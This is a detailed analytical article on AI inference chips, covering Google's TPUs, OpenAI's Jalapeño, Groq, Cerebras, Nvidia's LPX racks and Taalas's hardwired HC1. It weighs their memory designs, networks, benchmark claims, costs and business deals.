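Google's earlier inference versions of a TPU shared their basic design with the training chip. In April 2026 the company announced two different designs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Each can also do the other's job, but less efficiently. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google foresaw the growth of inference several years earlier.

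The 8t has more arithmetic capacity and comes in groups of 9,600 chips that share two petabytes of HBM. The 8i devotes more of its resources to memory, with 288 GB of HBM, 50% more than Ironwood, and 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood. Vahdat says that this SRAM keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip" and that Google sized it for the KV caches of reasoning models. However, the cache of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes 164 kB per token at 8 bits, so 384 MB would hold about 2,300 tokens. Newer models have smaller caches, and an operator can spread a conversation over several chips, but the weights of any large model must still come from HBM.

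The bigger change is the network. In an Ironwood system, each chip links directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and the two ends of each line of chips are connected to form a ring. This layout is called a torus. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, and each link it crosses is one hop. In a ring of 16 chips, the farthest chip is eight hops away. In a 1,024-chip torus of 8 by 8 by 16, it is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away.

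The 8i's network, which Google calls Boardfly, has a longest path of about seven hops at a similar size. The four chips on each board are all directly linked. Eight boards form a group in which every board has a link to every other, and 36 groups connect in the same way, for 1,152 chips. Data needs at most three hops to reach any chip in its own group, one across its board, one to another board and one across that board. A path between groups needs up to three hops within each group and one between them.

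Mixture-of-experts models benefit most because all the chips exchange data twice at every expert layer. Google's software runs these exchanges as collective operations, and each finishes only when its slowest message arrives, so the longest path matters.

Small delays add up across a model's layers. On Ironwood, according to Ibarra and colleagues, Google's engineers merged two small exchanges into one and saved about 80 microseconds per layer on DeepSeek-V3, or 4.6 milliseconds per token over its 58 expert layers. At 100 tokens a second for each user, the chips have only 10 milliseconds to produce each token. The 8i also has twice Ironwood's link speed and a dedicated engine for collective operations, which Vahdat says cuts the delay on the chip by up to five times.

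The number of hops is a crude measure, though. Ibarra and colleagues say their forthcoming tests show that the older torus beats Nvidia's one-hop switch in many cases when messages are small, as they are in expert layers.

Google claims the 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood on large models at low latency. Vahdat gives the number without that condition and names no model or number format. The format matters because the 8i can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers and Ironwood cannot, so some of the gain may come from switching to that format. Google promised to make the 8i generally available by the end of 2026. In September, SemiAnalysis had not yet tested the chip.

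### Ironwood against Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs

SemiAnalysis tested Ironwood against Nvidia's B200 and B300, and Ibarra and colleagues published the results in September 2026. The tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. All chips used 8-bit numbers, produced one token per step and did prefill and decode on the same machines. Costs are per million tokens of prompt and answer combined. Dividing by answer tokens alone would make them about nine times as high.

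| Operating point | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Median response in 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Ibarra and colleagues publish the costs in the lower two rows. The top row is calculated from their throughput figures and the hourly prices implied by their percentages, about $1.21 for Ironwood, $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300. At that operating point, each chip processes about 9,000 tokens a second and Ironwood is only 5% ahead, so nearly all of its 50% advantage over the B200 in tokens per dollar comes from its lower price.

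Nvidia's chips were faster than Ironwood over most of the range, and the B200 was also cheaper at a median response time of around 30 seconds. At the 20-token setting, users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. Nvidia also keeps its lead when its GPUs use 4-bit numbers, though this reduces quality somewhat.

The comparison leaves out Nvidia's best arrangement, a GB300 cabinet with separate GPUs for prefill and decode. Ibarra and colleagues tested it against Ironwood without that separation, because Google had not yet released the software for it. The cabinet gave about 30% more output per dollar at medium response times and roughly tied with Ironwood at other response times, even though they priced Ironwood at $1.03 an hour, their estimate of what it costs Google. Ibarra and colleagues, who are openly enthusiastic about Ironwood, expect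 the gap to close once the TPU software catches up.

Google chose the test model, and its engineers wrote much of the code. Some of their changes targeted the exact numbers of users the benchmark measures. Ibarra and colleagues say Google sensibly starts with models whose dimensions suit the grid, so a buyer who wants to run gpt-oss should not expect the same result. The software was still in private beta.

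SemiAnalysis makes its money by selling newsletter subscriptions and data models, including one of accelerator shipments and one of ownership costs. The hourly prices in these tests come from the ownership-cost model, whose breakdown is behind the paywall. Outsiders can repeat the speed measurements once the software is public, but the result of this comparison is decided by the hourly prices, which they cannot check.

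### Jalapeño's design

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño on 24 June with Broadcom, an American chip company that turns its customers' designs into finished silicon. Broadcom also supplies the network chips, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, builds the boards and racks. OpenAI says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, with help from its own models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025, which is still fast for a chip of this class.

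Jalapeño has 216 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, which it reads at 15.4 TB a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). At its peak of 13,400 TFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, it does about 870 operations per byte read. The GPU in Nvidia's GB300 cabinet does about 1,875, based on figures in the same article. Jalapeño therefore needs fewer than half as many users as that GPU to keep its arithmetic units busy.

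OpenAI's engineers also tried to remove delays unrelated to bandwidth. A GPU's cores reach memory through a complicated shared system, and they lose time starting each job and waiting for one another. These delays are noticeable only when the batch is small. Jalapeño has 64 groups of cores, each with its own nearby slice of the HBM, and a separate network for combining the groups' results.

Eight GB300 GPUs could together read, in 0.3 milliseconds, the 18.5 GB of 4-bit weights that DeepSeek-R1 needs for each token, but the shortest time between tokens in the GB300 results that OpenAI uses is 5.9 milliseconds. Jalapeño's shortest time is 1.43 milliseconds. Its memory is about twice as fast, but that cannot explain a fourfold difference, because reading the weights takes up so little of the time.

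In return, programmers have to place weights and caches in the right slice themselves. Shan and colleagues report that some of the chip's core routines take about 3,000 lines of hand-tuned code, and that OpenAI increasingly uses its coding model, Codex, to write them.

OpenAI also decided against separate machines for prefill and decode. The mix of long prompts and long answers changes during the day and from year to year, so a fixed split leaves one group of machines idle while requests queue for the other. Shan and colleagues accept this argument but think separation can still be the better choice where demand is large and predictable.

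### What OpenAI measured, and the claim of half the cost

The performance claims made in June included no numbers, but HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* reports a claim by Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, that early samples cut inference costs by about half compared with a typical AI GPU. Mint's *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip beats Nvidia Blackwell in AI inference tests* attributes the same figure to "the company". Neither article names the GPU, model or price used in the comparison.

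OpenAI published the numbers on 25 August, in a talk at the Hot Chips conference and in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). These are the closest it has come so far to the technical report it promised in June. The engineers ran SemiAnalysis's benchmark with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, again generating one token per step, and divided throughput by each chip's rated power.

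| Model | Nvidia system | Tokens/s per kilowatt, Jalapeño vs Nvidia | Fastest speed for a user, Jalapeño vs Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 | 1,459 vs 535 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 | 700 vs 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 | 694 vs 182 |

OpenAI also claims 104 times the GB300's throughput on R1 at equal speed per user. That comparison uses the highest speed the GB300 can reach, where it serves very few users at once, so it is a poor guide to normal use.

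Comparing performance per watt favours Jalapeño, which is rated at 700 watts against 1,400 for the GB300's GPU. Per chip, the GB300 is about 20% ahead on R1 and 30% ahead on Kimi K2.5, based on the same figures. Nvidia's customers also commonly use multi-token prediction, and TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that Jalapeño's best efficiency lead shrinks to about 1.5 times when the GB300 uses this technique.

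Electricity is a small part of the cost of a token, so a lead in tokens per watt does not become an equal lead in tokens per dollar. The lead per watt matters to OpenAI because, according to Shan and colleagues, the company has run short of data-centre power before money, and more tokens per watt lets it sell more tokens with the power it has.

Jalapeño does about 77% to 83% of a GB300 GPU's work on the two larger models, so to halve the cost of running them it would have to cost roughly 40% as much per hour. By SemiAnalysis's earlier figures, the GB300 costs about $2.65 an hour, so Jalapeño would have to cost between $1.00 and $1.10. SemiAnalysis estimates that Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour. Jalapeño could therefore plausibly run these models at half the cost of a Blackwell GPU, at least when neither chip uses multi-token prediction.

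Jalapeño's cost advantage looks doubtful against Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which also uses HBM4 and began shipping to customers in the summer of 2026. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with the results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published for Rubin in July, and found almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. Rubin's figures included multi-token prediction and Jalapeño's did not, so OpenAI could still improve its results by adding it. SemiAnalysis estimates a three- to fivefold gain from such techniques, though it has not seen them used on Jalapeño.

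These tests are only partly independent. OpenAI invited SemiAnalysis to its laboratory, where the analysts watched the benchmark run, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The analysts did confirm that the models scored as well on a mathematics test as they do on Nvidia's chips. They did not run the full suite, and they have no results for long conversations with many turns, which put more strain on the software. Nobody outside the two companies has tested the claim of half the cost.

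### Deployment

In August, OpenAI still planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that the company expected only a limited number of systems that year. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the chips arriving at the end of that year. In October, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* reported that the chip "is being deployed internally", which could mean anything from testing in a laboratory to serving live traffic.

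On 1 December The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* says Reuters could not verify the report and that SB Energy was still negotiating the loans. A pair of racks with 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power roughly 240,000 chips. There was no confirmation by then that Jalapeño was serving customers.

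### How many chips repay the design

Designing a chip has a fixed cost, which includes the engineers, the software and the factory's set-up charges, and the company pays it whether it makes a thousand chips or a million. Each chip then saves money compared with one from a supplier:

chips needed = fixed cost ÷ (saving per chip per hour × hours in service)

Companies rarely publish the fixed cost of developing a chip. The Indian Express' *What is OpenAI and Broadcom’s ‘Jalapeño’ AI chip* gives an unsourced figure of "tens of millions of dollars", which seems too low for a chip like this. Two hundred engineers at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, before any manufacturing.

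By SemiAnalysis's figures, Ironwood costs Google $0.70 an hour less than a B200, and the two do about the same work when speed per user is low. That saves about $24,500 per chip over four years, so a chip programme costing $500 million in total would pay for itself after about 20,000 chips, and one costing $2 billion after about 82,000. DeepSeek's whole service in early 2025 ran on about 1,800 GPUs, far below either threshold, while a single 300-megawatt site full of Jalapeños would exceed both.

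Most of the $0.70 is the supplier's margin, but a company without its own silicon team can avoid only part of it. OpenAI pays Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's, which Shan and colleagues call lower "though still high". Broadcom also reportedly asked Microsoft to guarantee the purchase of 40% of the first chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

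The saving can also disappear while the chip is in development, because the new chip has to be compared with the best one on sale when it arrives. Jalapeño arrives alongside Nvidia's Rubin, and Nvidia can also cut its prices. A customer with a working chip of its own can negotiate better prices with Nvidia, a benefit that the chip's cost per token doesn't include. The analyst Alexander Harrowell, quoted by TechRadar, says that about half of all spending on AI infrastructure comes from companies that have custom chip programmes or could start them.

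Models may also change before a custom chip recovers its development cost. OpenAI began work on Jalapeño in mid-2024, before DeepSeek-R1 existed, and most of the chips will arrive more than three years later. The first TPU's six test networks included no transformer, the design behind today's language models, because Google researchers did not publish it until 2017. TPUs remained useful because transformers also consist mainly of matrix multiplication. Smaller changes still add engineering costs. Google's engineers had to write and repeatedly rework code for Qwen3.5's recurrent calculation, which replaces part of the attention arithmetic and keeps a running summary of the text instead of a growing cache. If a new kind of model makes a chip uncompetitive after two years instead of four, the $500 million programme needs 41,000 chips to break even.

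OpenAI kept Jalapeño general. The chip handles small matrices without the TPU's padding problem. Its network, which accounts for about a tenth of the system's cost, can join 2,048 chips, more than today's models need. OpenAI says that its engineers, working with Codex, got the three open models running well within two months, although none was in the original plan. If that holds for other models, the software part of the fixed cost will fall, and companies will need to make fewer chips to recover the cost of a design. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft started their own chip programmes much earlier than OpenAI, but judge that neither has really got going.

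## Groq and Cerebras: chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Jalapeño and the TPUs keep a model's weights in HBM. Groq and Cerebras, two American companies that started about ten years ago, designed their chips without HBM and put the weights in SRAM, the much faster memory on the processor itself. Their machines generate text for a single user many times faster than a GPU does. But SRAM takes up so much silicon that a large model needs a huge amount of hardware to hold it. Nvidia paid for Groq's technology in December 2025 and now sells racks of Groq-designed chips to use alongside its GPUs.

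### Groq's advance schedule

While a GPU runs, its circuits choose which core takes the next job and which data may use a connection. These choices take a varying amount of time. Groq's chip, which the company calls a language processing unit (LPU), has no such circuits. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, Groq moved all of these choices into the compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chip. Before the model runs, the compiler fixes which unit does which calculation in every clock cycle. It can do this because a neural network goes through nearly the same steps whatever the text is, and because an SRAM read always takes the same number of cycles, unlike a DRAM read.

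The schedule also covers traffic between chips. Groq has to divide a model among hundreds of chips. To speed up a single answer, its engineers split each layer across many chips, which compute their parts at the same time and then combine the results. With one user, the pieces of data they exchange are tiny. Nvidia divides the time for each exchange into the transfer itself and a fixed delay beforehand, in which the chips pick a link, synchronise and resolve conflicts with other traffic. The current chip, Groq 3, sends data in 320-byte pieces, each of which crosses a link in about 23 nanoseconds. A fixed delay of even one microsecond would last over forty times as long as the transfer, so splitting the layer would save little time.

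The advance schedule removes most of that delay. Each chip sends its piece on the planned tick, and the receiving chip uses it on the tick it arrives. A chip can also send its first 320 bytes before finishing the rest of the calculation.

### Cerebras's whole wafer

Chip factories print many copies of a chip on a round disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Customers connect the separate chips through circuit boards and cables, which are slower than connections within the silicon. Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece and sells it as a single processor the size of a dinner plate. Every wafer has flaws, so the company includes spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones.

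According to Willison's *Cerebras Inference* (2024), the third version, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM and is 57 times the size of an H100. Each core therefore has about 49 kB of memory beside it. The ratios in Yuan and Long's comparison imply that the cores together read from memory at about 21,000 TB a second, about 6,000 times the H100's rate.

In August 2024, Cerebras advertised 1,800 tokens a second on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 450 on the 70-billion-parameter version. Willison, a software developer, got 1,833 tokens a second from the public demonstration. At 450 tokens a second, each of the larger model's 80 layers takes about 28 microseconds, but a core can read its entire memory in about two microseconds. Most of the time must therefore go on other things, such as passing results between cores, so faster memory would bring little further gain.

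### Why capacity becomes the cost

The original Groq chip holds 230 MB and can read all of it in about three microseconds. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 8 bits per parameter fills 305 of these chips. Even if the chips work one after another, they read the whole model in 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,140 tokens a second for one user, compared with 48 on an H100.

While one chip works on that user's token, the other 304 can process tokens for other users. But each user needs memory for a KV cache, and the weights already fill all 305 chips. The cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes 1.3 GB, or six more chips. A hundred such conversations need about 570 chips in addition to the original 305, for a total of about 875. Three H100s can hold the same weights and caches.

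At their theoretical maximum, the 875 Groq chips would generate 114,000 tokens a second for the hundred users, and the three H100s would generate 5,000. This is about 130 tokens a second per Groq chip and 1,670 per H100, so Groq's machine would match the H100s on cost per token only if each of its chips cost about a thirteenth as much as an H100 to buy and run. The estimate favours Groq because it ignores communication between chips, and 875 chips need much more of that than three. SemiAnalysis also concludes that SRAM machines are faster for each user, while GPUs have higher total throughput and lower costs.

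Mixture-of-experts models suit SRAM chips especially badly, because they reduce how much data is read for each token, which these chips do quickly anyway, but not how much must be stored. DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits takes up about 400 GB, and each token uses less than 5% of it.

| Chip | Memory | Reading speed | Chips needed for DeepSeek-R1's weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB of HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 5 |
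| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB of SRAM | about 21,000 TB/s | 10 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 150 TB/s | 800 |
| Groq, original chip | 0.23 GB of SRAM | 80 TB/s | about 1,700 |

Yuan and Long give a figure of nine wafers instead of ten, but nine hold only 396 GB, which would leave no room for caches. The 1,700 Groq chips would provide about 327,000 TFLOPS, about 65 times as much as the H100s that hold the same model.

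### The return of external memory

In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient". They think relying on SRAM alone was plausible when Groq and Cerebras started, but language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM. Ma and Patterson work for Google, which makes a competing chip, but products released since then support their view.

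Nvidia's rack of Groq chips has 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory beside its 128 GB of SRAM, and Nvidia designed it to work next to GPUs with HBM. Cerebras now uses AMD's GPUs to process prompts (prefill) in its cloud, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). Amazon's cloud division is combining its own Trainium 3 chips with Cerebras wafers in a similar way, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. Prefill is limited by the speed of arithmetic, so the wafer's fast memory would do little to speed it up.

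These combinations confirm that SRAM alone is not enough for the largest models, but that the chips are still useful for part of the work. Customers are paying for that part. CNA's *Cerebras lifts annual sales forecast on strong AI-linked demand, shares surge* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a multi-year, $20 billion agreement for computing power from Cerebras.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

In December 2025, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology without buying the company. It also hired most of Groq's engineers and its founder, Jonathan Ross, a former TPU engineer. The reported price was $20 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, this was a $17 billion licence fee plus $3 billion of Nvidia stock for the engineers who moved.

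According to its annual report, Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion, due within a year. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded almost six times as much, $14.4 billion, as goodwill. It attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology.

Companies must report most acquisitions to the US antitrust authorities, who can block them, but Groq did not file its $20 billion deal with Nvidia for review. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia that the deal appeared designed "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators", according to *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* in The Spokesman-Review. Nvidia replied that Groq "continues to be a separate and independent business".

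Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department opened an inquiry soon after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek fines, but Stanciuc thinks it is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Merger law mostly applies when one company gains control of another, and a licence that Groq can also grant to others does not give Nvidia that control. The department would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger even though the documents do not describe one.

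Two former Groq engineers, Benjamin Serebrin and Joshua Rubin, sued Groq's former board and Ross in Delaware on 2 October 2026. They say the board gave away the technology and the team without a shareholder vote, and that insiders received benefits that other shareholders did not. Groq calls the suit "meritless". The plaintiffs concede that no Delaware decision has directly answered the question they raise.

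Groq has stopped designing chips and now only sells cloud computing, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware, so it no longer competes with Nvidia as a chip designer, whatever the courts decide. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion in August 2026, about half its September 2025 valuation of $6.9 billion. It plans to be among the first to install Nvidia's Groq 3 racks, which use the technology it licensed to Nvidia.

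### How GPUs and Groq chips share a layer

Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX rack in March 2026, three months after the deal. The rack contains 256 chips with 500 MB of SRAM each, or 128 GB in total. Nvidia sells it as an addition to the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Rubin GPUs, and describes three ways to divide the work.

In the simplest arrangement, the GPUs process the prompt and send the KV cache to the Groq chips, which generate the whole answer. Their SRAM has to hold all the weights and every user's cache, so this arrangement suits smaller models.

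For very large models, Nvidia divides each layer between GPUs and Groq chips. The GPUs, which have room for the KV caches, run the attention step, which uses the cache to draw on the conversation so far. The Groq chips run the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately and contains the experts. For every token, the GPUs compute the first layer's attention and send the result to the LPX racks. The Groq chips there select and apply the experts and send their result back, and the GPUs start on the second layer.

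The Groq chips no longer hold any caches, only weights, which are the same for every user, so additional conversations take up no more SRAM. But the feed-forward weights are nearly the whole model, and this arrangement puts them in the memory with the least capacity. The Cryptonomist (2026) gives their share of the model's weights as 97.7% for DeepSeek-R1, counting its extra parts for multi-token prediction, and 98.9% for Kimi K2.

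The two machines also have to exchange data very quickly. R1 has 58 expert layers, so each token needs at least 58 round trips. Nvidia's target for agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, is up to 1,500 tokens a second. At 1,500 tokens a second, each token has 0.67 milliseconds, or about 11 microseconds for each expert layer. In that time the data must cross between the racks twice and both kinds of chip must do their calculations.

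In the third arrangement, the Groq chips run a small model that predicts the next several tokens, and the GPUs check the predictions with the large model. Only the small model has to fit in SRAM, so this needs the least Groq hardware. The gain depends on how often the predictions are right.

### Four racks for a trillion parameters

A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 500 GB. Each LPX rack holds 128 GB, so the weights alone need four racks, or 1,024 chips, with 12 GB to spare. Two of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 cabinet can hold the same weights. Moving the attention weights to the GPUs saves only 1% or 2% of the space.

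The true number of racks may be higher, because Nvidia quotes the Groq 3's speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and Tom's Hardware lists support for Nvidia's 4-bit format as a feature of the Groq 3's planned successor, the LP35. At 8 bits, the model would need eight racks. The two-trillion-parameter model in Nvidia's projections would need eight racks at 4 bits and sixteen at 8 bits.

More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, by an independent chip analyst, questions whether LPX racks suit trillion-parameter models and suggests they may be more useful for coding models of around 70 billion parameters. It also reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said up to 25% of an installation could be Groq chips. If he meant a quarter of the racks, four LPX racks would go with twelve GPU racks, or 864 GPUs. Few operators have enough users to keep that many GPUs busy with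 one model.

### One measurement and several projections

Nvidia claims that adding LPX to Vera Rubin gives "up to 35x higher throughput per megawatt" on trillion-parameter models, though it labels the underlying performance as projected and subject to change. The baseline is the older GB200 cabinet at 400 tokens a second per user, according to a summary on daily.dev. At that speed a GB200 cabinet can serve very few people at a time. In SemiAnalysis's tests on DeepSeek-R1, the GB200's cost per token was already 75 times as high at 250 tokens a second per user as at 25. A new machine could therefore have 35 times the throughput per megawatt at such speeds without being any cheaper at ordinary ones.

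The main independent measurement is of a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, a dense open-weight model from Google with 31 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and the services that run them, tested it in August 2026. An LPX system wrote a median of 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000. An H100 running the same model at 8 bits could write at most about 108 tokens a second for one user if each pass over the weights produced one token.

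Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the LPX result came from a private endpoint before release, while the competing figures came from live public services. A public service shares its machines among customers, while the private endpoint may have served only the tester. The test therefore shows how fast the hardware can generate text, but not how many people it can serve at that speed at once, which determines the cost.

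Some of the speed may also come from guessing tokens ahead. Nvidia's own test on coding questions gave a median of 4,767 tokens a second, and a fifth of the answers exceeded 5,500. A machine with a fixed schedule should take about the same time for every step, so differences this large suggest that some steps produced several tokens. Guessing ahead is a legitimate technique, but GPUs can use it too.

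Only projections are available for larger models. In August, Nvidia published a chart for LPX with Vera Rubin running a two-trillion-parameter version of gpt-oss, which Nvidia made by scaling up OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model. Nobody has published a measured cost per token for LPX. Nebius, which Nvidia calls the first AI cloud to adopt the racks, planned to have them online by the end of 2026.

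### Who pays for speed

Nvidia's case for LPX rests on prices as well as speed. It projects ten times more revenue per watt, from a table of assumed prices per million tokens:

| Tier | Assumed price | Model | Stored context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 tokens |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 |
| High | $6 | Unnamed mixture of experts, 2 trillion | 128,000 |
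| Premium | $45 | Same model | 400,000 |
| Ultra | $150 | Same model | 400,000 |

The premium tier uses the same model as the $6 tier, so the extra $39 pays for speed and a longer context. The hardware seller chose these prices, and the projected revenue depends on customers paying them.

People reading an answer have little reason to pay for extra speed, because even 100 tokens a second is faster than anyone reads. Agents are a more likely market. A coding agent reads files, writes a change, runs a test and reads the result, and it usually has to finish each step before starting the next. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit* (2026), Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters that 100 tokens a second would be far too slow for agents that communicate with one another.

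Suppose an agent writes a million tokens in 200 consecutive steps. At 100 tokens a second, this takes 2.8 hours and costs $6 at Nvidia's assumed price. At 1,500 tokens a second, it takes 11 minutes and costs $45. The customer pays $39 more to save about 2.6 hours, or $15 per hour. That is worth paying if a software engineer is waiting for the result, but not if the job runs overnight.

The speedup is smaller when the agent also has to wait for other programs. If the tests it runs take an hour in total, the whole job falls from 3.8 hours to 1.2, so it runs about three times faster instead of fifteen. A customer with many independent tasks can run several ordinary agents at once and finish sooner without paying for faster ones.

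OpenAI ran a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras's wafers. In August 2026 it previewed Ultrafast, a faster service tier for its larger GPT-5.6 Sol model, also on Cerebras hardware. In November, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts that the company did not have enough capacity for a broad rollout of Ultrafast.

That shortage suggests there is demand for fast tokens, but it isn't evidence that customers will pay $45 per million for them. Cerebras's cloud and services revenue more than tripled to $144.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. The company also signed Microsoft as a cloud customer, and Oracle plans to offer its chips from the summer of 2027. To increase its capacity, Cerebras has contracted for 700 megawatts of data-centre power by the end of 2027. But it forecasts an operating margin of about zero for the fourth quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's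 *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026).

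## Taalas: one model built permanently into a chip

Groq's and Cerebras's chips keep a model's weights in SRAM, which software can overwrite, so the same chip can run different models. Taalas, a start-up that three former AMD engineers founded in Toronto in 2023, makes the weights part of the chip's physical structure, so software cannot change them. Its HC1 chip, shown in February 2026, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024.

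### How HC1 stores the model

HC1 stores the model's weights in read-only memory. The factory sets each bit permanently when it makes the chip, by making or leaving out a connection in the wiring. This takes much less silicon than SRAM, which needs six transistors per bit because each cell must be able to take a new value at any time and hold it.

HC1 measures 815 square millimetres and has about 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it in a 6-nanometre process. The chip has fewer than seven transistors per weight, including those used for arithmetic and everything else. Storing the weights in SRAM would take 18 transistors each even at 3 bits per weight, or 144 billion in total.

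Each weight sits beside the circuits that multiply by it, so HC1 avoids fetching weights, the step that limits a GPU's speed in decode. The numbers for the current token flow into a layer, the circuits there multiply them by weights already in place, and the results go on to the next layer. A TPU's grid works in a similar way, but it holds only one block of weights at a time and has to keep loading new ones.

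HC1 does about 270 trillion operations a second at its claimed speed, a seventh of the H100's peak. But an H100 running the same model for one user at 8 bits can do no more than about 7 trillion a second.

The chip also has some SRAM for data that must change, namely the KV cache and small fine-tuning adapters. The size of this SRAM is probably the tightest limit on what HC1 can do. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 66 kB of cache per token at 8 bits per value, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 524 MB. Storing that in SRAM would take 25 billion transistors, nearly half of those on the chip. Taalas tested HC1 with a prompt and an answer of 1,000 tokens each, which together need a quarter as much memory. Customers can set the context length, but long documents or many conversations at once are unlikely to fit.

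The adapters are of a type called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a fixed weight matrix W and an input x, the chip calculates

output = Wx + B(Ax)

where A and B are two thin matrices in SRAM. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With A at 16 by 4,096 and B at 4,096 by 16, the adapter has 131,000, less than 1% as many. A customer can train A and B to give the model a different style or make it better at a particular task, while W stays as the factory made it.

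### A new model in two months

A factory builds a chip in layers and prints the pattern of each layer through a stencil called a mask. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports Taalas's claim that only two of HC1's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. The company can therefore reuse nearly all of the design and the masks. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, its chief executive, Bajic, claims that the company can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months.

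HC1 came out 19 months after Llama 3.1, though that time included designing the platform. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, guessed that the lead time for new models is quite long. A second model on the same platform would be a better test of the lead time. Bajic expected one, a mid-sized reasoning model, to reach his laboratory in the spring of 2026, but reports on the company in November included results only for Llama.

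### The claimed speed, power and cost

Taalas claims that its chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

Taalas's claim about speed is the best supported. Heise online's reporters got almost 16,000 tokens a second from the public chatbot. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports that the chatbot displayed speeds of 15,000 to 16,000 for ordinary questions. When its reviewer asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot produced an outline in 0.064 seconds. Even 15,000 tokens a second is nearly eight times what Artificial Analysis measured on Cerebras's service with the same model.

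The power claim is harder to make sense of. The card draws about 250 watts, according to The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter post by a Taalas contractor. An H200 is rated at 700 watts, under three times as much, and heise online gives 15 kilowatts for Cerebras's wafer, 60 times as much. Neither is a factor of ten, and Bajic does not say which machine he means. He does not explain the factor of twenty in build cost either, and Taalas announced no price for the chip.

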